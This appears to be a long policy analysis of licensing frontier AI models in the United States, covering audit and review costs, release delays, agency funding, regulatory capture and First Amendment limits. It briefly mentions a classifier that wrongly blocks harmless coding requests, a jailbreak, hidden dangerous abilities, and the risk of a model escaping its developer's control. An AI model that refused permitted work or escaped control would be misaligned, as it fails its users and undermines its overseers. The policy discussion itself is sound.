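No developer has yet applied for a licence to release an AI model, so the closest figures come from audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives what it calls loose estimates, with very high uncertainty, for outside audits of different depths. An audit of a few weeks to a few months, in which the auditors mostly take the company's word, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. For $1 million or more, auditors would spend months gathering their own evidence, repeating the company's tests and checking that the model on sale is the one they examined. Continuous auditing that could catch a company hiding things might cost several million dollars a year.

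A licence would probably need at least the middle level of audit. The cheapest audit can miss abilities that appear only with skilled prompting or extra tools, as Heron's dangerous abilities did.

The developer also pays for its own testing. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip to have AI systems search for ways round the model's safeguards. At $1.44 an hour, the low 2023 rental price that Kapoor and Narayanan quoted, that comes to about $1 million before salaries. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. Neither company needed a licence to release its model. For a developer that already does this work, a licence would add the cost of the outside audit, the written safety case and the time spent answering officials.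 A few million dollars seems plausible for that added cost, and $10 million would be a pessimistic guess.

Some European figures look much worse. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for one system and add as much as 17% to development costs. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) cites a 2021 estimate of €16,800 to €23,000 for certification, or 10% to 14% of development costs. The 2021 estimate implies a system that cost only about €165,000 to build. Applying the same percentages to a $1 billion model would give a cost of at least $100 million, far above any of the audit estimates.

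The 2024 paper also describes a real audit, which is more informative. In late 2021 auditors spent 14 weeks reviewing how the drug company AstraZeneca governed its AI projects. The work took about 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, and included no technical tests of any model.

Official fees in other industries give a sense of what governments charge. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* sets the fee for a new medicine with clinical data at $4,600,753 for fiscal year 2027. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate for 2026 is $337, or $154 for some work on advanced reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. A 10,000-hour review would cost the applicant $3.37 million, or $1.54 million at the lower rate. An FDA review takes six to ten months, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear commission to decide on new reactors within 18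 months.

These fees pay for officials' time, not for the clinical trials or engineering, which usually cost far more. The owner of a medicine or a reactor also has many years to earn the money back, while a frontier model may be ahead of its rivals for only a few months. However, testing a model doesn't require recruiting patients or doing any construction. The comparison shows that a fee of a few million dollars is normal for a high-risk product, but it is a poor guide to how long an AI review should take.

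### Waiting for a decision

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the model's limited preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). That month probably added little delay, since OpenAI was spending several weeks on its own safety testing anyway. The preview began on 26 June 2026, twelve days before the model's reported clearance, according to the Center for American Progress. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the launch followed on 9 July. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

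Neither case is a good guide to licensing, because officials were not working through a list of requirements and both companies had the White House's attention, which an applicant far back in a queue would not have.

Supporters of licensing can argue that delays like these are short compared with the months it takes to train a model. Readers can check this in the table, which assumes a model that takes four months to train and leads its rivals for six.

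| Delay | Length | Compared with training | Compared with time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, preview to clearance | 12 days | 10% | 7% |
| Fable 5, export controls | 18 days | 15% | 10% |
| Heron, planned launch to approval | 80 days | 66% | 44% |
| A drug review at the slow end | 10 months | 250% | 167% |

The claim is true of the two real cases but not of the longer reviews. Training time also seems the wrong measure, because what a developer loses by waiting depends on how soon a competitor overtakes it. If every developer waits equally long, competitors' models arrive later too, and each developer loses much less. A developer that waits alone doesn't get this benefit, as was the case for Anthropic in mid-June, when OpenAI could still sell GPT-5.5.

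### Running the regulator

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Anthropic announced Mythos.

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published the most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs. It put the total at $84 million a year, or $26 million for a minimal version that would run only basic evaluations. The largest item was $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. To reach the total, the Institute listed the tasks that the administration had given CAISI and estimated the staff for each, allowing about $350,000 a year per technical employee, including overheads. It then added support staff, contractors and computing, and compared the result with the UK's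 AI Security Institute.

Other proposals are in the same range. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, a figure he takes from the America First Policy Institute and the first draft of the Great American AI Act. Representative Obernolte told a House hearing in July that CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His bill to put CAISI into law provides $20 million. He had proposed raising that to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the exact need. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* suggests $67 million to $155 million a year, plus setup costs of $155 million to $275 million. The center would include a computing facility secure enough to hold companies' weights, which a licensing agency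 would also need.

None of these estimates includes the work of deciding licence applications, but its cost can be roughly calculated. Epoch AI's projections imply about 20 new models above 10^26 operations in 2026, and about 57 a year from 2027 to 2029. If ten specialists spent three months on each model, at $350,000 a year per person, each review would cost $875,000. Reviewing every model would then cost $17.5 million in 2026 and about $50 million in each of the next three years. On those assumptions, $100 million a year could pay for a narrow licensing system, at least while few models needed a licence. It might not be enough if the threshold stayed fixed or every variant of a model needed its own review.

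Staff may be harder to find than money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in private companies. At this rate, twenty reviews would need 50 specialists working all year. An agency with only 25 would finish ten reviews and start the next year with ten applicants waiting. Taxpayers would spend less, but developers would wait longer to release their models and customers would wait longer to use them.

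Developers could also pay for the agency. In the FDA's drug programme, application fees supply 20% of the revenue and annual fees on medicines already on sale supply the rest, according to a Federal Register notice. The nuclear commission proposed a similar split for 2026, with $189.4 million from fees for particular services and $630.3 million from annual fees, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). If 20 applicants covered the whole budget of a $100 million AI agency, each would pay $5 million. Under the FDA's split, each would pay $1 million, and companies with approved models on the market would pay the remaining $80 million.

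These sums are large for CAISI but small for an industry in which Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion in one quarter. Established regulators cost much more than the AI proposals would. The FDA expects about $1.5 billion in basic revenue from its prescription drug fees in 2027, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The FDA handles far more products than an AI agency would at first, though an agency that began with 20 models might grow.

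### Useful products delayed or never built

Part of the cost of the GPT-5.6 delay can be estimated. OpenAI described Terra, the middle-sized version, as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price. A business that spent $1 million a month on GPT-5.5, and could have switched to Terra for the same work, would have saved $500,000 a month. Waiting from 26 June to 9 July therefore cost it a little over $200,000. OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to estimate the national total for all such businesses.

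For a whole model, the loss from delay could be much larger than the application cost. Suppose Heron would bring its users $5 billion in benefits over two years, or about $48 million a week, beyond what they get from existing models. If the eleven-week delay means they lose those weeks for good, they lose about $530 million. If Heron stays useful for just as long after a later start, they get most of the benefit eventually and lose much less. The size of the loss depends mainly on how quickly a better model replaces Heron, which nobody can know in advance.

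Approval can also make a product worse. When Fable 5's new classifier wrongly blocks a harmless coding request, the user gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. This problem continues after the wait is over and affects programmers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak.

The hardest losses to measure are the products that licensing deters developers from building. A developer that drops a project because it fears a long review never files an application. Economists can sometimes estimate these losses by comparing countries with stricter and looser rules, but no country has licensed frontier models long enough for that comparison.

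### Why fixed costs weigh on small developers

Preparing an application takes about as much work for a small developer as for a large one. Suppose each application costs $10 million, of which $4 million pays for official testing and $6 million for the developer's own preparation. The table shows the burden on a developer with a budget of $1 billion and on one with a budget of $50 million.

| Rule | $1 billion budget | $50 million budget |
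|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the full cost | $10 million (1%) | $10 million (20%) |
| Developers below $100 million are exempt | $10 million (1%) | Nothing |
| The public pays for official testing | $6 million (0.6%) | $6 million (12%) |

Exempting small developers removes their burden completely, but it also removes the check on any that have a dangerous model. Public funding keeps the check but covers less than half of the cost, because small developers still have to write their own safety cases. The FDA offers narrower help. It can waive the fee for a small business's first application, or where the fee would be a significant barrier to innovation.

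A compute threshold also protects small developers from licensing costs at present. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 28 million hours to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the training run costs about $56 million, slightly more than the smaller developer's whole budget. As chips become cheaper, a developer of that size could exceed the threshold, and would then owe a fifth of its budget for a license application.

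Training costs at the frontier have been rising, which makes a fixed licensing cost a smaller share of the total. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4's training run at $41 million and cites a 2024 prediction by Dario Amodei that models would soon cost around $10 billion. A $10 million license application would have added 24% to the first figure and would add 0.1% to the second.

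Waiting for a license may cost a small developer more than applying for one. If it spends its $50 million over a year and has nothing else to sell, an eleven-week wait uses up more than $10 million in salaries and rent. A large company can keep selling its previous model while it waits. A firm deadline would limit the cost of delay, but fee exemptions and public testing would not.

### The innovation objection

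Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, argues that companies will experiment less and improve their models less often if a review leaves them unsure when they may launch, or in what form. Foreign competitors will face fewer constraints, so he expects the rule to put American industry at a disadvantage while doing little to keep dangerous abilities out of criminals' hands. He would rather spend the effort on fixing insecure software, which criminals were exploiting long before frontier AI.

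Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), that established companies can absorb the cost of approval more easily than startups, and that developers will make their products more alike to meet the same requirements. He also doubts that the spending would improve safety much. Even developers with full access to their own models cannot stop them from stating falsehoods as fact, so he thinks an official certificate might give the public false confidence. He prefers to rely on companies' concern for their reputations and on lawsuits after harm occurs. He cites the example of Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public without being ordered to.

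Neither Castro nor Lyons estimates what licensing would cost for AI. Their point about small firms follows from simple arithmetic, and the classifier that blocks harmless requests is a real example of approval making a product worse. Their prediction that licensing would reduce innovation is plausible, but the size of the reduction is unknown. The Mythos example is a single case of a company holding back a model, and a company with less money or more pressure from rivals might act differently. A licensing law could make foreign companies pay the same costs to sell in the United States, but not elsewhere.

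### What a serious accident would cost

Supporters answer that the costs of licensing are small compared with those of a catastrophe. Suppose the system costs $1 billion a year ($100 million for the agency, $200 million for 20 applications and $700 million in delayed benefits). If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, licensing breaks even by lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. If it would cost $100 billion, the chance has to fall by a full percentage point. For accidents that cost $1 billion, licensing would have to prevent one every year.

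The arithmetic is sound, but every input except the agency's budget is close to a guess. No study has measured how much a licence would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks the reduction would be tiny, because tests miss too much or criminals use foreign models, can accept the calculation and still oppose licensing. For the largest catastrophes, however, a very small reduction is enough to justify the cost.

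An accident could also hurt the AI industry itself, as Matheny warned in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists compares the possible damage to what the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor did to nuclear power. That history doesn't clearly favour licensing, because the plant was licensed, American utilities had already been cancelling reactors before 1979, and part of the later cost came from stricter regulation after the accident.

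### The value of predictable rules

Sexton argues that arbitrary government action also slows innovation, and supporters have some evidence for this, though only from companies' own statements. OpenAI complained that the process for GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from users and defenders, and asked for a repeatable one. On the day officials lifted the controls on Fable 5, Anthropic asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Both companies had just lost sales because of decisions they could not plan for. The nuclear commission made a similar argument for its new fee rule, which lets applicants know in advance the most they could have to pay.

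A predictable review time is easier to plan around than an unpredictable one with the same average. If every review takes 30 days, a developer can schedule its launch and its customers can prepare for it. If half of all models clear review immediately and the rest wait 60 days, the average is still 30 days, but a developer can't know in advance which launch date to put in a contract.

A licensing law would be predictable only if it had deadlines and published criteria, and it might have neither. A law that required only testing or disclosure could be just as predictable and would delay fewer releases. Licensing would add cost and delay if the government would otherwise leave releases alone, but a licence with a 30-day limit might cost developers less than more orders like the one of 12 June.

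## Would licensing entrench the largest AI companies?

Large companies sometimes ask the government to regulate them, as Anthropic did on the day it got Fable 5 back. Economists have long suspected that such companies expect the rules to protect them from competitors. They call it regulatory capture when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, over the public.

The best-known version of the theory is in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A favourable rule brings a lot of money to a few companies, so they have good reason to organise and lobby for it. The cost is spread over millions of customers, each of whom loses too little to oppose it. Stigler thought an established industry would often prefer limits on new entrants to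 a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it.

One of his examples was the licence that airlines needed from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly scheduled routes between states. The board had not let any new company join the main group of carriers since Congress created it in 1938. Congress ended the system in 1978.

### The argument applied to AI

Suppose the leading AI developers call for licences. Few other people understand the technology, so officials ask these companies to help write the criteria, which end up resembling what the companies already do. The companies pass easily, while a newcomer has to build the same safety operation from scratch. The licensing agency hires its experts from the same companies, and many hope to go back. After a few years, few new companies get a licence.

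Several prominent people argued in 2023 that licensing would entrench the largest AI companies, after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, which had the support of sincere Baptists and of bootleggers who profited from the ban. He likened the heads of AI companies to the bootleggers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that large companies were using fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. These critics had interests too, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups and Meta was publishing its models' weights.

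Parts of the argument need little further proof. A fixed cost is a bigger burden for a small developer than for a large one, and the largest companies already do much of the testing that a licence would require. The licensing agency would almost certainly have to hire from them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) writes that the expertise it would need barely exists anywhere else.

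The claim that the leading companies would write the licensing criteria has some support, because they clearly try to influence policy, though they may not succeed. Evidence is harder to find that these companies want licences or that licences would keep rivals out.

### Interviews and political money

The most direct study of that influence is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would count as capture in the United States, which companies were seeking influence, and how. The table lists the methods the experts mentioned most often.

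| Method | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which issues get attention | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for instance through funding | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' deference to people of high status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts mainly feared that capture would leave the country with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Andreessen and LeCun had warned of nearly the opposite. But 17 interviews are a small sample, and they record what experts believed, not how often a company changed a rule.

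Lobbying has grown a lot since Altman's testimony. OpenAI's disclosed federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Election spending was soon much larger. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposes what it considers excessive AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

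Both sides therefore received money, but the side favoring lighter rules received about five times as much. This is consistent with Stigler's theory, which predicts that companies will seek whatever rules benefit them, including no rules at all. The spending does not fit well with the narrower claim that the biggest AI companies are paying for a licensing regime that benefits them.

### What the companies now ask for

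In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for federal legislation. OpenAI's blueprint, which Khan reproduces and annotates, would require CAISI testing of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the testing requirement would therefore constrain developers least when the agency was most overworked.

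In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) went further and wrote that there should be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Under one option it set out, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy more models until it had fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

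This is a strong power but not a licence, because a developer that met its duties could release a model without waiting for approval. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes the proposal as far stricter than anything Washington was then seriously considering, and sure to bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance.

Four months later, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices weakened that accusation but gave critics a different one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed that the bill represented the framework's proposals. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion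 in damage, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model on the market. Hashim thought the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop.

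| | OpenAI's blueprint (June) | Anthropic's framework (June) | Anthropic's draft bill (leaked in October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | By CAISI before release, plus private audits | By at least one qualified evaluator, at regular intervals | By evaluators who certify themselves |
| Can officials stop a release? | No | Yes, in one of several ways | Only by winning in court |
| State laws on the same risks | Give way | Stay, unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Mostly give way |
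| Who pays private evaluators? | The developer hires its auditor | Pooled or public money, among other options | The developer may |

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court requirement as a guard against abuse but agreed that the bar could not be so high that officials never used the power. He also promised to revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's reply at length and rejects most of it. Mowshowitz wants officials to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He takes the risk of government abuse seriously, but he thinks the draft put the company's business interests ahead of safety.

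Google has shown even less interest in a licensing agency. In June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, it told the Commerce Department that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which existing agencies would regulate AI in their own fields with technical help from a central body. In March 2025 it asked the White House for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models.

None of these documents proposes requiring official approval before every frontier release. Altman did ask for something like that in 2023, but by 2025 he was calling prior approval "disastrous". The claim that incumbents want licensing therefore had decent support when people first made it, but has little now. The record since then fits what the experts in Wei et al. feared much better, because the companies mostly ask for duties they already meet, protection from stricter state laws, and limits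 on what officials can do to them.

Companies that oppose licensing could still do harm if Congress passed a licensing law anyway, because they would then have a strong reason to shape the licence criteria.

### A leader who wants everyone to slow down

In a September essay, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), lists five elements for legislation, including evaluators embedded in the companies and speed limits to prevent models from taking over AI research entirely. The legislation he describes is much stronger than the leaked draft.

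Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to the September essay by noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Amodei (2026) had anticipated part of this criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that Anthropic had advocated regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture.

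A speed limit could protect the leading company or help its rivals, and which it does depends more on how Congress defines the limit than on Amodei's motives. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of ability and its closest rival scores 80. If the law lets each company improve by at most 10% a quarter, and both grow at that limit, they score about 146 and 117 after a year. The gap has widened from 20 points to about 29, and the rival cannot overtake a leader that keeps growing at the limit, however good the rival's research is. If the law instead sets a ceiling of 110 for everyone, the rival, growing at the same 10% a quarter, catches up within the year.

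### Whom would a licence keep out?

Supporters of licensing reply that a licence limited to the largest developers would burden the incumbents first. Anthropic's proposed scope, for example, covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A laboratory with no products to sell could therefore be covered because of its research spending, which would not happen under the July FRONTIER Act. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly stressed that rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

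The reply is correct for a startup below the threshold. But the same exemption would cover the developer of a dangerous model like Heron, whose yearly revenue and spending are both too low to require a license. Congress can close that gap by lowering the threshold, but this would burden more small companies.

The exemption also ends just as a startup becomes a serious competitor. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. Most closed-model developers would pay little for these checks compared with the cost of building a frontier model, though the wait for a decision could matter more.

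Open-weight developers have more to fear, because a licence would probably amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models. Companies that sell access to closed models would then face no competition from developers that give similar models away. The safety reasons for such a rule may be good, whoever profits from it. But this is where a strict licence best serves the interests of Anthropic and OpenAI, so officials should be especially careful about accepting the companies' own estimates of how dangerous open models are.

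Under the airline board, a new airline had to show that the public needed its service, which let existing carriers argue that their own flights were enough. A safety licence would depend only on whether the model is safe, so rivals could not object that the market already has enough models. Congress could preserve this protection for newcomers by forbidding the agency to consider competition between applicants. The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks would weaken the protection if that test came to govern licences, because an incumbent could argue that a newcomer's model offers few benefits beyond those of existing models.

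### Capture without a licence

Weak or voluntary rules don't prevent capture either, since a company that writes its own rules has no need to capture a regulator. ARI wrote in August that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years, and that no outside standard had prevented this.

Informal government power can also favour those with contacts in government. Sexton cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials triggered the order against Fable 5. Amazon's motives are unclear, because it develops competing models but is also a large investor in Anthropic. Whatever its motives, its access to senior officials led to another company's product being taken off the market, and outsiders had no hearing at which to question the evidence.

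These examples weaken the case for leaving things as they are, but licensing could still be worse. A captured disclosure office accepts thin reports, whereas a captured licensing agency can delay rivals' releases and tell the public that a model with weak safeguards is safe.

Other licensing agencies have a mixed record, sometimes even within a single agency. The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after none of the 11 members of its expert panel had endorsed the main evidence that the drug worked. Three advisers resigned, and a congressional investigation later criticised how closely agency staff had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen. The two cases suggest that outsiders can detect capture more easily when an agency has to consult independent experts in public, since few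 people would have known how weak the evidence for Aduhelm was without the panel's vote.

### Verifiers whom the companies pay

The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on private verifiers, so AI companies could capture the verifiers as well as the regulator. Sexton warns that verifiers may become rubber stamps because the laboratories they audit pay them.

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest. From the 1970s, the banks and companies that issued bonds paid the agencies to rate those bonds, and an issuer that disliked a likely rating could go to another agency. Regulations also required many investors to rely on ratings, so issuers needed the ratings even when the analysis was poor. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis.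 Moody's later downgraded 83% of those securities.

A verifier of AI models might depend on its clients even more, because it would have so few potential clients. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. A verifier with two clients of equal size would lose half its income by offending one.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but evaluators could still worry about losing the next contract, as the rating agencies did. The draft also set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. In a comment that Hashim quotes, Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to be the cheapest and least bothersome.

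Anthropic itself had described this danger in June, in a framework that calls it "evaluator shopping" and suggests that officials could rate evaluators and assign the best of them to developers at random, with money from a common industry fund. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with a very similar remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The experiment was run with the state regulator and covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator chose the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors for accuracy.

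Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories responded by polluting less. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from repeat measurements.

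The remedy would probably work less well for AI. An engineer can check a smoke reading by measuring again, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. Random assignment also requires a pool of competent verifiers, and hardly any exist yet. ARI would therefore have the government provide the assurance at first and gradually hand it over to government-approved private firms. Khan also thinks officials could assess the laboratories directly because there are so few of them. Direct assessment avoids the conflict of interest over payment, but it makes the officials' independence matter more.

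### Protecting the agency

Congress, fees or both could fund the agency. If Congress funds it, companies can lobby for cuts after an unwelcome decision. Fees are steadier, but they can give the industry influence over how the agency works. The FDA negotiates its review targets with drug companies every five years, when its fee programme comes up for renewal. A flat levy on every large developer, whether or not it gets a licence, would at least remove the agency's incentive to approve models to raise income.

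Control over the tests may matter as much as money. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work with the developers whose models it would measure to develop ways of tracking AI's progress at improving itself, known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Khan warns that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". If the agency copied one incumbent's monitoring software into its criteria, a startup with an equally safe but different design would have to rebuild its product. The agency could avoid this by specifying the result, such as how many attacks get through, and letting each developer choose the method. Khan would let companies contribute expertise but have the agency publish the methods, get independent scientists to check them and keep the final say.

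Publishing the agency's licensing decisions would help outsiders notice favouritism. The agency could report how long each applicant waited, what it had to change and why officials approved or refused its model. If startups waited 90 days and the largest companies 30, journalists and legislators would have reason to investigate, although the startups might have filed weaker applications. The agency could not publish everything, because details of some tests would teach criminals how to attack hospitals. OpenAI's blueprint would let companies redact their own reports to protect trade secrets, and Khan wants them to give the regulator an unredacted copy. Anthropic's framework would have the outside evaluator comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate.

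Limits on moving between the agency and the industry involve a harder tradeoff. Senior US officials already have to wait at least a year before lobbying their former department. A longer ban would protect the agency better, but a specialist who could earn several times as much at Anthropic may not take a government job that bars them from the industry for three years afterwards. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan proposes temporary tours of duty in government but doesn't mention any such limits.

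A recruit who keeps stock in a former employer could stay out of decisions about that company, but refusing a licence to a rival would also raise the stock's value. With only five or so companies at the frontier, a recruit who also had to avoid the company's direct rivals would have almost nothing left to review. Requiring recruits to sell their shares works better, and it will be easier once the companies are publicly traded.

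A last safeguard is to let outsiders challenge the agency's decisions. A developer that is denied a license has an obvious reason to appeal, but nobody has the same reason to contest a lenient approval, because the people it endangers are scattered and may not know about it. Stigler made the same point about customers. Congress could fund an independent office to argue against approval in the most important cases, or give public-interest groups a right to submit evidence. Either would slow some decisions, and incumbents could exploit an open procedure by sending lawyers and experts to raise doubts about every new competitor. The agency could refuse to hear arguments about competition, but incumbents' experts can usually find a real safety question to raise about a rival's model.

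## Would a licensing power be lawful, and could it be abused?

A developer denied a license could argue that officials had misjudged its model. It could also argue that they had no right to require a license, either because the First Amendment protects the release as speech or because no statute gives the agency that power. Lawyers made both kinds of argument in 2026 against the government's orders concerning Anthropic.

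### Permission before publication

American courts are far more suspicious of rules that stop people from publishing, which they call prior restraints, than of rules that punish people afterwards. After publication, a jury can read the words and weigh the harm, but if an official blocks publication, the public never finds out what the words said.

In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority would have blocked publication only if disclosure were sure to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a district judge thought an article in *The Progressive* magazine on how hydrogen bombs work met that standard, and he barred its publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on his decision.

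Licensing is a prior restraint that an official imposes. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Baltimore theatre owner who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court also set conditions for such licensing schemes. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. The censor has to prove that the film is unlawful, and the court has to rule promptly. Other cases require precise standards, so that officials can't refuse whatever they dislike.

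These conditions, applied in full to AI, would rule out a true licence, under which a developer must wait until the agency decides, however long that takes. Heron's developer applied on 1 May, and the tests on hospital software took place in July. With a 30-day limit, officials would have had to take an unfinished case to a judge at the end of May or let Heron launch.

The Court has since relaxed the conditions for some licences. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), on licences for sex shops, the controlling opinion still required a quick decision and access to the courts, but did not make the city start the lawsuit. Its reasons were that the city wasn't judging the content of any book or film, and that a business with so much at stake would sue for itself. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require *Freedman*'s procedures for park permits that were decided without regard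 to what people wanted to say. A model licence might qualify for similar treatment, depending on whether the agency judges the content of a model's output or what the model does.

### Is a model speech?

The best-known cases about code concern 1990s export controls on encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a government licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment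 protects source code, but said that judges must also consider what the code does when it runs, and that national security can outweigh the programmer's interest.

Weights are a harder case because people don't communicate by reading billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. The *Bernstein* panel had left open whether its reasoning covered object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can barely read. Comparing weights to object code seems right for a company selling access to Heron. The comparison is less convincing for a university that publishes a small model so that other researchers can study its internal workings, as researchers did when they found the pattern behind refusals.

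EFF, the digital-rights group that supported Bernstein, holds that code is still speech and that freedom of expression requires access to tools like AI models. But it accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules, if they are rational and evenhanded.

A model's answers look much more like speech than its weights do. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that, without protection, the government could dictate what models may and must say. Its author, Corbin Barthold, relies on the public's right to receive information, so on his view it doesn't matter that a model isn't a person. In *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argue that a model intends nothing, so its output is not speech and users have no speech right to receive it. Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks the outputs are not protected speech, but that rules on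 models still burden people's own speaking and listening, as rules on loudspeakers do, and should therefore face a milder First Amendment review.

### How strict would a court be?

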